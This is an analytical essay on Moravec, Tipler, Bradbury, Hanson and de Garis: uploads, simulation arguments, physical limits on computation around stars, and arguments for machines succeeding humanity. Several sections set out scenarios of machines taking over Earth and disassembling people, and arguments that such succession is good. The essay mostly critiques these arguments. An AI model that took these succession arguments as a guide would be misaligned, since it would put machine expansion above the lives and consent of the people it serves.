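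Moravec compared an uploaded person to someone in a deep diving suit, plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. The upload's software would have to present another program as an animal or a demon, and money as gold coins. Its mind would then have to turn these pictures back into abstract information. Moravec estimated that a person with a simulated body and surroundings takes up a thousand times as much memory as the mind alone, so a rival without them could run a thousand minds in the same space.

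This is why Moravec expected uploads to shed their simulated bodies, keeping only the sights, smells and faces they would notice. They would then buy better thinking procedures from the AIs, one at a time, until nothing human was left.

This resembles the gradual replacement that turns a person into an upload, except that in uploading each new part does the same job as the old one, which is why Moravec thinks the person survives. In the cyberspace, each new part is worth buying because it does something different.

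In *After Life*, Moravec had described another way a person could gradually disappear. Minds could copy memories and skills from one another, and other people's would often be better than one's own. Eventually "you will remember mostly other people's experiences", while your own memories would live on in other minds.

The pressure to change falls on those who have to work. In Moravec's account of Earth, machines outperform people at everything, but people live comfortably because they tax the machines or own shares in them. An upload who owned a few asteroids could likewise rent them out and keep its simulated body, provided its neighbours respected its property. In the 1993 essay, Moravec says an Ex that fails to keep up is "likely to be eaten", with its matter and useful thoughts reorganised to serve another's goals. So uploads lose their humanity less because of the market than because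 nobody protects their property.

### What happens to Earth

Moravec expected Earth to be safe for a while. Its companies would have to obey the laws in their software and join forces against any company that broke those laws, and this arrangement might grow into a planetary defence against the Exes. Platt objected that these were rules to deal with robots that had already broken the first set, and that the system seemed fundamentally unstable. Moravec agreed that it was unstable, and said that writing the laws well would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

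Moravec did not expect the laws to save humanity in the end. He thought the Exes would develop faster than the robots on Earth and would eventually want the planet for themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt, but he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless" because people would never know what had happened to them.

The 1997 essay describes the takeover from the machines' side. The "somewhat backward" robots that guard Earth cannot stop the cyberspace, because it takes over the material they are made of. It arrives about as fast as any warning could. It records what it consumes, including geological wonders, old Voyager spacecraft and whole alien biospheres. All of these may continue as simulations, with any inhabitants unaware of the change. Earth's robots may go on defending a simulated Earth full of simulated people.

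Moravec considered this good news for humanity. He expected the machines to take an interest in people as their ancestors, just as people are interested in the origin of life. He also thought staying as we are would be more dangerous, since a disease, an asteroid or a change in the Sun would sooner or later destroy a species that could not adapt. He told Platt that the robots would not mean human extinction "any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of their parents. The comparison leaves out that the machines in his scheme would take the people of Earth apart for materials. Those people would survive only if a simulation of a person is that person, and only for as long as the machines chose to run the simulations.

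In 1993, Moravec had been more hopeful about how the Exes would behave. He argued that long-lived beings who could remember billions of others would need a good reputation, because cheats would find no partners. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" he asked. This gives Exes a reason to treat each other well, but people on Earth would have little to offer a superintelligence in trade and no way to punish it. In the same essay, Moravec says that people who leave Earth too late may routinely be eaten.

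Many readers were appalled. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay on Moravec's ideas. Moravec answered that nobody would force these machines on anyone, because people would choose to buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that could learn, then one that seemed to care about them. People may well make each of those choices, but in Moravec's scenario the takeover comes from the space divisions of bankrupt companies, and nobody on Earth gets a chance to refuse it.

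### Whether the present is a replay

"Pigs in Cyberspace" ends by arguing that the present moment "almost certainly is" a replay of history in the thoughts of machine minds. The minds of the cyberspace would have as little in common with us as we have with bacteria, but they might occasionally think about us, as people occasionally think about bacteria. A powerful enough mind that thought about a person from the past in enough detail would recreate that person, alive and conscious. Even if such minds spent only a tiny part of their energy on human history, they would replay all of it many times. Moravec told Platt more simply that the robots will recreate us any number of times, but the original world exists "at most, only once".

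Moravec's estimates support the claim that replays would use few of the machines' resources. He calculated that 10^28 bits could store everyone alive in 1997 and their surroundings. One trillionth of the memory in his converted solar system could hold a hundred trillion copies of that world. If the machines run N replays of our history and nobody inside can tell them from the original, the chance of being in the original is 1 in N + 1, which is practically zero when N is large.

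But this chance applies only if the replays exist. Moravec told Platt that his projection of the future was at least 50 percent probable. If it were exactly 50 percent, the chance that we are in a replay would be no more than about 50 percent, because there would be an equal chance that no replays exist. To conclude that we are almost certainly in a replay, Moravec had to either be almost certain of his projection or hold that a universe with more minds in it is for that reason more likely to be ours, a principle that philosophers dispute.

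The comparison with bacteria also gives his argument little support. Biologists who study bacteria do not recreate whole bacterial lives in their heads, because a rough model answers most of their questions. Superminds curious about the twentieth century might also use rough models that contained no conscious people. Moravec expected them to save effort by leaving out anything redundant. His argument requires at least some superminds to include the inner lives of everyone involved in their models.

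Accurate replays would also need records. Moravec imagined minds "somewhere intermediate between Sherlock Holmes and God" reconstructing the past from clues gathered across the solar system. But much of the evidence has already left the solar system as light. Light that reflected off Earth in 1500 is now more than 500 light years away, and a bubble expanding more slowly than light will never catch it. Tipler dealt with missing records by proposing to simulate every possible person. Moravec allowed the replays to be inaccurate, and thought the present was most likely a fabrication that had never physically happened.

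Another difficulty is that Moravec worked out how many replays there could be from facts about atoms, stars and computers. If our world is made up, those facts may be made up too, and we can learn little from them about what the machines outside can do. He could reply that anyone who trusts the facts must conclude that there will be many replays, and will then find it hard to believe they are one of the originals. Even so, the argument would give more reason to doubt our picture of the universe than to accept his account of who is running it.

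In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a similar argument in "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" He argued that at least one of three things is true: species like ours almost always die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, civilisations that can run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Platt wrote in Boing Boing's *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation* (2007) that Moravec had put forward "exactly the same concept" in the 1990s. Moravec and Bostrom both count one original against a great many copies. But Moravec took it for granted that machines would spread through space and think about us, while Bostrom's argument leaves open whether anyone will ever run the simulations, so he could stop short of saying that we live in one.

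By the end of the decade Moravec held a stranger view. In *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes* (1999), a message to an online discussion group, he summarised the seventh chapter of *Robot*. He argued that if a simulated mind can be conscious, then all possible universes are equally real, and we are most likely to find ourselves in one that takes very little information to describe, which he identified as the "boring physical universe". This argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence that the present is a replay, unless the simplest way to produce us is a physical universe that later fills with machines that remember it.

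## Estimates of how much computation matter and starlight could support (1991 to 2000)

Moravec's count of cities estimated how many minds the atoms of the solar system could store, but not the energy needed to run them. During the 1990s a loose group of physicists, programmers and enthusiasts tried to work out how fast matter can compute, how much of a star's light a computer could use, and where the heat would go.

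### From programmable matter to Jupiter brains

In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, who built computers at MIT for simulating physics, described what they called programmable matter. It would be made of a huge number of small, identical processors, each exchanging data only with its neighbours. In nature, too, what happens at one point depends directly only on what is next to it. A block of these processors could therefore simulate a flowing liquid, and it could grow to any size without longer wires. "Computronium" began as a name for this material.

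Toffoli and Margolus wanted a better tool for simulation, but the word "computronium" has since acquired a broader meaning. Pablo's entry *Computronium*, in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, defines it as any arrangement of physical resources optimised for computing. On that definition there is no single best computronium, because a material that works well close to a star may work poorly somewhere cold.

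The broader meaning suited the Extropians, who hoped that technology would remove the limits on human life and intelligence. Sandberg writes in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* that the term "Jupiter brain" caught on in the early 1990s on their mailing list. It meant a gigantic computer that housed software minds, perhaps one enormous intellect or a whole society. Sandberg adds that it need not be the size of Jupiter or resemble a brain.

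*RE: Jupiter brain substrate*, a 1999 message to the list, is typical of the early estimates. It starts from the engineer Eric Drexler's designs for computers with molecule-sized parts, which suggest about 10^20 instructions a second per cubic centimetre. A ball 100,000 kilometres across, with a tenth of its mass devoted to computing, would perform about 10^49 instructions a second.

The estimate leaves out heat. Even if each instruction erased only one bit at room temperature, Landauer's principle implies that the ball would need about 75 times the Sun's output. To radiate that much power, its surface would have to be at about 60,000 degrees, ten times as hot as the surface of the Sun. No molecular machine could survive this, and erasing bits at that temperature would take 200 times as much energy as at room temperature.

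### Bradbury's nested shells

The programmer Robert Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, told the list that Jupiter brains were obsolete. He argued that a computer the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. A simple calculation supports the first objection, since a body with Jupiter's surface area that absorbed the Sun's whole output would settle at about 18,000 degrees.

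Bradbury instead proposed spreading the computers around the star in nested shells. He called this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls. Each shell is a swarm of separate computers in orbit. The innermost swarm captures sunlight, uses it to compute and radiates waste heat outwards. The next swarm is cooler and runs on that heat, and so on until the last one radiates at a temperature not far above that of empty space. Bradbury wanted each swarm to orbit as close to the star as its materials would allow, to keep signal paths short. He listed titanium carbide, diamond, gallium arsenide, silicon and superconductors as possible materials for different distances.

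He estimated that a single shell of computronium might use about 30 percent of the star's energy, and nested shells 80 to 90 percent. The difference comes from imperfect engineering, because in theory one shell would do just as well. Suppose a shell receives power L as heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature T₂. It can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of this power into useful work. If it spends all the work on erasing bits at temperature T₂, the number it can erase each second is

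N = (L/(k ln 2)) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

When several shells pass heat outward, the total rate at which they can erase bits depends only on the temperatures of the sunlight and the outermost shell, because the temperatures in between cancel out. Sunlight has a temperature of about 5,800 degrees above absolute zero. An inner shell at 1,000 degrees could erase 3.3 × 10^46 bits a second and an outer one at 300 degrees another 9.3 × 10^46. A single shell at 300 degrees could erase 1.26 × 10^47, the same as the two combined. Nested shells are still useful if the machines that convert light into power waste much of it, because the next shell can use some of what the last one lost. They also let some of the computers work close together near the star.

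### What the Sun's output would buy

The basic estimate for one star takes two steps. At 300 degrees above absolute zero, which is close to room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Dividing this by the cost of one erasure gives about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

This estimate assumes that the computers capture all the sunlight and use none of it for cooling, communication or repairs. It also ignores the roughly 5 percent that even a perfect engine must lose at this temperature. Finally, it assumes that each erasure uses only the theoretical minimum energy, which a real device can approach only by working slowly.

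Bradbury's own figure for a star was much lower, at about 10^42 operations a second. That rate allows 3.8 × 10^-16 joules for each operation, enough to erase 130,000 bits at the theoretical minimum. Part of the gap comes from the units, since one processor operation can involve many erasures. The rest arises because Bradbury based the figure on nanocomputers that engineers had designed on paper, which would use more energy than the minimum. Bostrom later used Bradbury's figure to estimate how many lives the future could hold.

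To work out how many minds a given amount of computation could support, these writers needed an estimate of how many operations a second the human brain performs, and their estimates differed by a factor of up to a million. In *Re: Blue Gene*, a message about a planned IBM supercomputer, Bradbury (1999) replied to someone who had estimated 10^17 that Moravec's numbers implied about 10^14. He also multiplied the 20 billion neurons of the neocortex by the 10 to 100 times a second that each can fire, which gave only 10^11 to 10^12. This counts each firing as a single operation, although the signal reaches thousands of other cells. Ten years earlier, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) had estimated 10^13 to 10^16 from the brain's energy use.

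| Source of the brain estimate | Operations per second in one brain | Brains that 10^42 operations per second could run |
|---|---|---|
| Bradbury, from neurons in the neocortex | 10^11 to 10^12 | 10^30 to 10^31 |
| Merkle, from energy use | 10^13 to 10^16 | 10^26 to 10^29 |
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 10^28 |
| Higher figure common on the list | 10^17 | 10^25 |

Bradbury wrote that a Matrioshka brain would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thinking capacity of the human population. With six billion people alive in 1999, this implies roughly 10^16 to 10^17 operations a second for each person, so he must have used a figure near the top of the range.

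If a mind needs as many operations as the highest estimate, Bradbury's Matrioshka brain could run 10^25 minds and would be no more energy-efficient than living brains. A living brain uses about 20 watts, so the Sun's output could in principle power 1.9 × 10^25 of them, about twice as many. The Matrioshka brain would use less energy per mind only if a mind needs fewer operations than that estimate. Dyson's measure, 10^23 bits for each second of a person's life, implies that the Sun could support about 10^24 people, which is essentially the Sun's power divided by the 200 watts that a human body gives off.

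A bigger star could support more computation. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a proposal by the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams for swarms of microscopic processors that would orbit a giant star and process about 3 × 10^50 bits a second. At the 150 to 200 kelvin they expect, Landauer's principle implies that this would take more than a thousand times the Sun's power output. Such a swarm would glow in the infrared, and existing surveys contain about 200 objects that roughly match its expected appearance.

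### Why big minds are slow

Sandberg brought these limits together in a 1999 paper, "The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects". Hanson (1999) announced the paper to the list in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* and included its abstract, in which Sandberg argues that physics limits information processing "and hence the possible forms of intelligent beings".

One of his measures shows whether a large computer can act as a unit. The course notes *Matrioshka Brains*, which summarise the paper, give it as

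S = size / (time × velocity)

where the time is how long one step of computation takes and the velocity is that of the signals inside. A human brain is about 10 centimetres across, takes about a millisecond per step and has signals that travel at up to 100 metres a second, so S is about 1. A signal can cross the brain in the time one part needs for one step. When S is much larger than 1, each part goes through many steps before it hears from the far side, and the parts have to work mostly on their own.

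In the later blog post, Sandberg calculates how large a computer can be if signals travelling at the speed of light have to keep it synchronised. If each step takes a nanosecond, its radius can be no more than about 15 centimetres. A computer the size of the Earth could take only 25 steps a second. Larger systems are possible, but they need a hierarchy in which small, fast groups work closely together and exchange results more slowly with distant groups. Sandberg notes that the universe might seem to move at a comfortable speed to a civilisation built this way as a whole, but seem frozen to its individual members.

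A colder shell around the Sun can perform more erasures with the same sunlight, but it must be larger to radiate the heat, so signals take longer to cross it. At temperature T, the number of erasures scales as 1/T and the radius as 1/T². The following figures assume a single shell that radiates the Sun's whole output from its outer surface, with no losses in converting the light.

| Temperature of the shell (degrees above absolute zero) | Erasures per second | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Time for light to cross |
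|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^46 | 0.15 | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1.7 | 29 minutes |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10^48 | 170 | 2 days |
| 10 | 4 × 10^48 | 1,500 | 18 days |

If the shell at 300 degrees had to be as unified as a human brain, it could take one step every 29 minutes and would need about 20 days to think what a person thinks in one second. The shell at 30 degrees could do ten times as much computing but would need more than five years for the same thought. Like Moravec's cyberspace, a Matrioshka brain could devote its full computing power to many fast minds or one slow one, but not to a single fast one.

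Material would also be scarce for the colder shells. Spreading all the planets evenly over the shell at 30 degrees would provide about 320 grams per square metre, most of it Jupiter's hydrogen and helium. The shell at 10 degrees would have 4 grams per square metre.

### Packing the computers together

Putting everything in one compact lump would shorten the signals, but heat makes this hard. Heat production grows with volume and radiation only with surface area. Sandberg shows that a ball cooled only by its own glow can have a radius of at most

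R = 3σT⁴/P

where σ is the constant that relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates, T is its surface temperature and P is the heat it produces per cubic metre. Almost any solid melts by about 3,600 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, a ball that produced heat as densely as a computer chip could have a radius of no more than 29 centimetres. One that produced heat as densely as a human brain could reach two kilometres.

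Drexler's molecular computers would produce about 10^12 watts of heat per cubic metre when running at a billion steps a second. By Sandberg's formula, a ball of them could cool itself only if its radius were less than 0.03 millimetres. Pumping coolant through it helps, but in a large ball the pipes take up so much space that the volume left for computing grows only with the square of the radius. Bradbury quoted Drexler's remark that this heat "exceeds any possible means of cooling", and concluded in *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999) that nobody could build a cubic metre of computronium that ran for very long.

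Running more slowly makes much larger machines possible. Sandberg gives the example of a ball of circuits made from quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons. At full speed, the ball could have a radius of about 470 metres. At 3 percent of full speed, each cubic metre would produce a thousandth of the heat, so the radius could be a thousand times larger and the volume a billion times larger. The slower ball would do about 30 million times as much computing in total.

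Wiring takes up even more room than cooling. Sandberg's 1999 paper describes a design called Zeus, a cold, diamond-like sphere of about 9,000 kilometres that computes reversibly. Only the outermost 1.35 kilometres contain processors and memory. More than 99.9 percent of the volume is optical links between them, even though most processors communicate only with nearby ones.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

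In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd asked what the laws of physics allow a computer to do, leaving aside how to build one. His example was a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

The speed limit comes from a theorem by Margolus, the co-inventor of programmable matter, and Lev Levitin. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that can be reliably distinguished from the first. Each logical operation involves such a change, so the computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

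This is about 4,000 times the number of bits that the Sun's whole output could erase in a second at room temperature. The two limits don't conflict, because Landauer's principle concerns only the energy lost as heat, while Lloyd's limit depends on the energy the computer contains, which it can in principle reuse for the next operation.

Lloyd calculated the maximum memory, about 2 × 10^31 bits, from the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same total energy as the laptop. To use all of it, the laptop would have to convert its entire mass into radiation at almost 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, and even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing them would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

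Compressing the laptop would bring its parts closer together and let them work more as a unit. If compressed far enough, it would become a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. It would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, and a signal could travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. But its memory would shrink to 4 × 10^16 bits, and it would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds. Lloyd leaves open whether anyone could program such an object, even in principle.

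His figure for ordinary matter is more useful. If most of the 10^25 or so atomic nuclei in a one-kilogram computer each stored a bit, and ordinary electrical forces changed each bit 10^15 times a second, the computer would perform about 10^40 operations a second. At that rate, 100 kilograms of matter could match Bradbury's figure for a whole star. But if every operation erased a bit at room temperature, one kilogram would produce 3 × 10^19 watts of heat. To run on a kilowatt, the computer could erase at most one bit in about 3 × 10^16 operations.

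### Which limits are physical laws

Any builder would have to obey the speed of light, Lloyd's speed limit, Landauer's principle and the limit on how much heat a surface can radiate at a given temperature. To reach an estimate of 10^42 operations a second, Bradbury also had to assume particular machines with particular energy needs. The 3,600-degree melting point comes from known materials, the heat of Drexler's computers comes from one design at one speed, and the amount of wiring in Zeus depends on how its processors are connected. Better engineering could change any of these figures.

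In *M-Brain memories* (1999), Bradbury told Sandberg that he had tried to rely only on technology that existed or soon would, whereas Sandberg's estimates of memory went down to the Bekenstein bound. For storage, Bradbury proposed pulses of light circulating between the computers. He thought these could hold 10^15 to 10^27 terabytes, a range that suggests even his cautious assumptions left a great deal undecided.

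Reversible computing makes the biggest difference to these estimates, because an operation need not release heat unless it erases information. At 300 kelvin, the Sun's output could power only 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second. But if just one operation in a million erased a bit, and the hardware wasted no other energy, it could power up to 10^53 operations a second. Reversible computing therefore has no fixed limit on operations per watt. Bradbury pointed out that a reversible computer needs extra circuits to keep intermediate results, or extra time to undo its calculations. Lloyd showed that errors also set a minimum on the heat released, because removing an error means erasing information.

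The computer scientist Wei Dai argued on the list that reversible computing made the Matrioshka design inefficient. He saw no reason to collect energy, compute and erase bits all in the same place. Dai suggested a cold central computer that never erased anything and sent its unwanted bits to the edge of the civilisation, or to black holes. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of only about 60 billionths of a degree, so in principle erasing a bit there would take about 40 million times less energy than in empty space. Bradbury found the black holes "very interesting" but doubted the cold central computer. He said it would need enormous radiators, which would force its parts further apart.

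### Computers in orbit in 2026

Bradbury thought people could start building a Matrioshka brain with the Pentium chips of 1999 and replace them with nanocomputers later. Companies have begun putting AI computers into orbit to run on sunlight, but for commercial reasons and on a far smaller scale.

When Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, noted that the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity's total electricity production. The first prototype launched on 1 October 2026. *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) describes it as the size of a fridge. It carries four of Google's AI chips, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026), and the mission will test how they cope with vibration, radiation and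 extreme temperatures. By the end of the month, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reported an AI response from orbit.

Elon Musk's company SpaceX has much larger plans. In its January 2026 application to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX called its proposed network a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. In November the commission authorised up to a million satellites, despite objections from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (Slashdot, *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites*, 2026). The satellites in the network, called Starmind, are to be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). The first satellites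 are due by 2033 (Aviation Week, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

*One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) puts the full network's computing power at 175 gigawatts, or 175 kilowatts per satellite. To shed that much heat at 300 kelvin, each satellite would need about 190 square metres of radiator with both sides facing cold space.

The whole network would use about 5 × 10^-16 of the Sun's output. The Earth intercepts about a million times that much power in sunlight. SpaceX would have to double the network's power 51 times to match the Sun's output, and long before then it would run out of room around the Earth and have to build around the Sun.

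## Why machine succession came to look like destiny

Some people who worked on intelligent machines believed that machines would take over the universe and that they should, though estimates of how much computation matter could perform don't show either. *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* draws on the nine months its writer spent at Moravec's robot laboratory in 1986. It describes a staff researcher there who said that spacefaring robots would replace humans in about fifty years. The writer was frightened because the researcher thought this was a good thing and was working his hardest to make it happen.

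The writers who thought on a cosmic scale had five main arguments for machine succession. They often moved from predicting that machines will replace us to judging that they should, without defending the step. These claims are separate, since someone could accept the prediction and dread it, or like the idea and doubt that it will ever happen.

### Fitness for space

Moravec and Tipler argued that machines will be the ones to spread through space because they can cope with it and human bodies cannot. Moravec pointed out that machines had already gone farther than people, though they behaved as inflexibly as insects. Tipler added that uploaded minds can withstand any acceleration, while a human body can withstand only a few gravities for a short time.

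For a ship carrying people, weight is a much bigger problem than acceleration, which matters very little. People need air, food, shielding and somewhere to live, and a thousand-tonne ship needs a million times as much energy as Tipler's one-kilogram probe to reach the same speed. A ship that speeds up at one gravity, which would feel like standing on Earth, reaches 90 percent of light speed in about two years. If it takes another two years to slow down, it gets to the nearest star in a little over six years, compared with five for Tipler's probes.

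Machines will therefore probably go first, but arriving first wouldn't automatically give them control of the places they reach. The Voyager spacecraft have gone farther than any person and still belong to NASA. Machines could also build habitats for people who arrive later.

A defender could answer that nobody can supervise a machine at such distances. A machine at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for Earth to answer a question, so it would have to run itself and might develop plans of its own. This worry is serious, but it now depends on whether engineers can build machines whose goals last, not on the weakness of human bodies. And even if machines are well suited to space, that does not give them a right to it.

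### Competition at the frontier

The competition argument is that if some colonists expand faster than others, and whoever arrives first keeps what they find, the fastest will end up with most of the universe, regardless of what anyone wants. Moravec had relied on this idea since 1978. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) turned it into an economic model.

In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. A colony grows at one oasis and then launches "seeds" towards others. At the frontier, where every oasis is still free, each colony founds on average

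G = R/(C × A)

new colonies. R is the amount of resources the colony has when it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose each frontier colony founds two new ones. A colony that launched slightly earlier, with fewer resources, might found only one and a half on average, but its descendants would still multiply, and they would pull ahead of the rest. Others could then overtake them by launching earlier still. This stops only when G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, falls to one, because lineages that launched any sooner would die out. The frontier therefore moves at the highest average speed colonists can sustain, and a colony that launches a billion seeds can expect only one to succeed.

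Such a race strongly favors tough seeds. If seeds face a constant risk per light year, halving that risk increases their chance of survival to its square root. If one in a trillion ordinary seeds survives, one in a million would survive at half the risk, and one in a thousand at a quarter of the risk. Hanson's seeds need not be machines, but small, tough machines that copy themselves quickly would have an obvious advantage over people.

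Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use up whatever allows fast growth and move on. Slow projects, such as collecting most of a star's light, aren't worthwhile, and anyone left behind hurries to catch up. This is nearly the opposite of Moravec's scenario, in which the settled interior becomes one vast computer. So even if competition guaranteed that machines would spread, the regions they passed through might be left with abandoned mines and very little thinking.

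Early coordination could prevent the race. Hanson assumes that colonists have different values or can develop them, that they act independently, and that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars. But while everyone still lives in one solar system, a government or treaty could in principle control which probes leave and what goals they carry. If all the probes had the same goals and copied them faithfully, there would be no variation in goals for selection to act on. Hanson (2008) accepts that the outcome depends on "how strongly our descendants coordinate their behavior during a crucial era".

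An agreement to restrain colonists would be hard to enforce. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a message to Wei Dai from March 1998, Hanson argued that the effort needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the rest grows roughly exponentially with their lead. An agreement would therefore have to stop them before they launched, which would take enormous power over everyone in the solar system. In Hanson's model, colonists with the preferences that win at the frontier would stay at home until economic growth slowed, so there may be plenty of time to arrange this. No agreement on Earth could restrain another civilisation, but we see no sign of one, which suggests that none is close.

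Selection also needs many generations, which probes hopping from star to star would provide. *Space races* points out that a plan like the one in *Eternity in six hours*, which sends probes directly to other galaxies, would involve only a few generations, so competition might favour different strategies.

Even if the race happens, the winners may not keep most of the universe, because more patient colonists might own most of the matter behind the frontier. Dai suggested in the same exchange that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would need to work out a model. He acknowledges in his paper that its most serious gap may be its omission of slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who could live on what the first wave left. A second wave moving at 79 percent of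 the speed of the first would cover about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49.

Selection arguments can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who thought the distances between stars would weed out civilisations bent on material growth and leave the Galaxy to "stable, highly ethical and spiritual" ones. Hanson himself argues that selection favours speed, but he doesn't suggest that being fast makes the winners good.

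### Survival

Stars die, so any mind that stays beside one will die too. To survive, minds must spread and eventually change their bodies. Moravec concluded that machines are our best chance of a future. Dyson accepted these premises but expected life to change by evolving over billions of years.

Moravec writes in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. This doesn't alarm him much because he thinks of them as our children. He says we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

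The astronomical dates don't justify a hurry to replace people with machines. The Sun will make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, while Moravec expected robots to overtake people within decades. To outlive the Sun, people would have to move to another star, but machines wouldn't have to replace them. The smallest stars shine for trillions of years. Biological life becomes hopeless only when the last stars go cold, which on Dyson's estimate is about a hundred thousand times further off than the end of life on Earth.

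Moravec's better reason for urgency was that a disease or an asteroid could strike at any time. But settlements on several worlds would protect people against most such disasters without humans having to give way to machines. He could also reply that no species lasts a billion years unchanged, so our distant descendants won't be human whatever we do. This is probably true, but it is no reason to prefer machines to other descendants, or to make the change this century.

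The argument also uses "survival" in two senses. In *Mind Children*, Moravec describes a "genetic takeover" that is complete once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture can then evolve without human biology. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes another passage from the book, in which a "tide of cultural change" sweeps the human race away. In this account human culture survives, but the people who want to survive do not. Someone who cares mainly about culture may find this comforting. Comparing the machines to children doesn't help the argument much, since few people think parents should die when they stop being useful.

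### Physical law

Tipler treated survival as a law of nature because he thought the known laws of physics would contradict one another unless life took control of the universe. He ends the argument with "If the laws of physics be for us, who can be against us?", which replaces God with the laws of physics in a line from St Paul. Danaylov (2013), in *Frank J. Tipler*, calls this the most interesting quotation from an interview with Tipler.

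Even if Tipler's physics were right, it would give people alive today very little assurance. It requires only that some intelligent life be in control at the end of the universe. Tipler believes we are alone, so he can say this life will descend from us, but it need not be human.

A guaranteed result also gives nobody a reason to work for it. If life is certain to take over the universe, it will do so whether people build their successors quickly or slowly, and whether or not they insist on staying alive. Tipler could answer that the laws work through people's choices. He compares life guiding the universe to the computers that steer an unstable jet fighter, which stays in the air only because they keep correcting its flight. But then the laws imply that somebody will make the necessary choices, without establishing which of the possible routes is best.

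### Magnitude, and de Garis's Cosmists

The last argument is that the universe is so large that human concerns are negligible and should not stand in the way of beings who could take part in it. Moravec hinted at this when he compared human concerns to those of bacteria. Hugo de Garis, a researcher who builds artificial brains, made it the basis of an ideology.

De Garis (1989), in *What If AI Succeeds?*, predicted that twenty-first-century politics would center on which species should dominate the Earth, and called for a world conference on the question. He called the future machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. By the time of Finney (1997), *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, de Garis had named the two sides. Cosmists want to build artilects even though the artilects might exterminate humanity, and Terrans want to stop the Cosmists.

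The fullest short statement of this view is de Garis's 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, which has the same title as his 2005 book. He estimates that a human brain processes 10^16 bits a second, from 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, signalling up to ten times a second. An artilect the size of an asteroid, with one bit on each atom, could process 10^52 bits a second, 10^36 times as many as a brain. De Garis grants that someone would still have to make such a machine intelligent.

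De Garis's "big picture" argument is that people live "a puny 80 years" in a universe billions of years old, with a trillion trillion stars, and that their preoccupations "seem pathetic in comparison". The same comparison would make artilects seem pathetic too. An artilect ten kilometres across would be several thousand times the size of a person, but the visible universe would still be about 10^23 times wider than the artilect. De Garis also recommends Cosmism as a "scientist's religion" that satisfies people's religious impulses. Those impulses are human preoccupations too, so if the size of the universe makes our other concerns pathetic, it makes this one pathetic as well.

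A more careful Cosmist would appeal to what artilects could understand and experience. If a greater ability to think makes a mind matter more, one artilect might matter more than all of humanity. That is at least a claim about value, but multiplying neurons by connections doesn't justify it.

Even someone who accepts that claim has little reason to accept human extinction. The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so artilects would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. The larger the universe is, the smaller the share that humanity needs. De Garis would answer that nobody can predict what artilects will do, so anyone who builds them has to take the risk. Then it matters how great the risk is and who has agreed to it. De Garis has his Terrans complain that the Cosmists would be gambling with everyone's lives, and pointing to the size of the universe does not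 answer that complaint.

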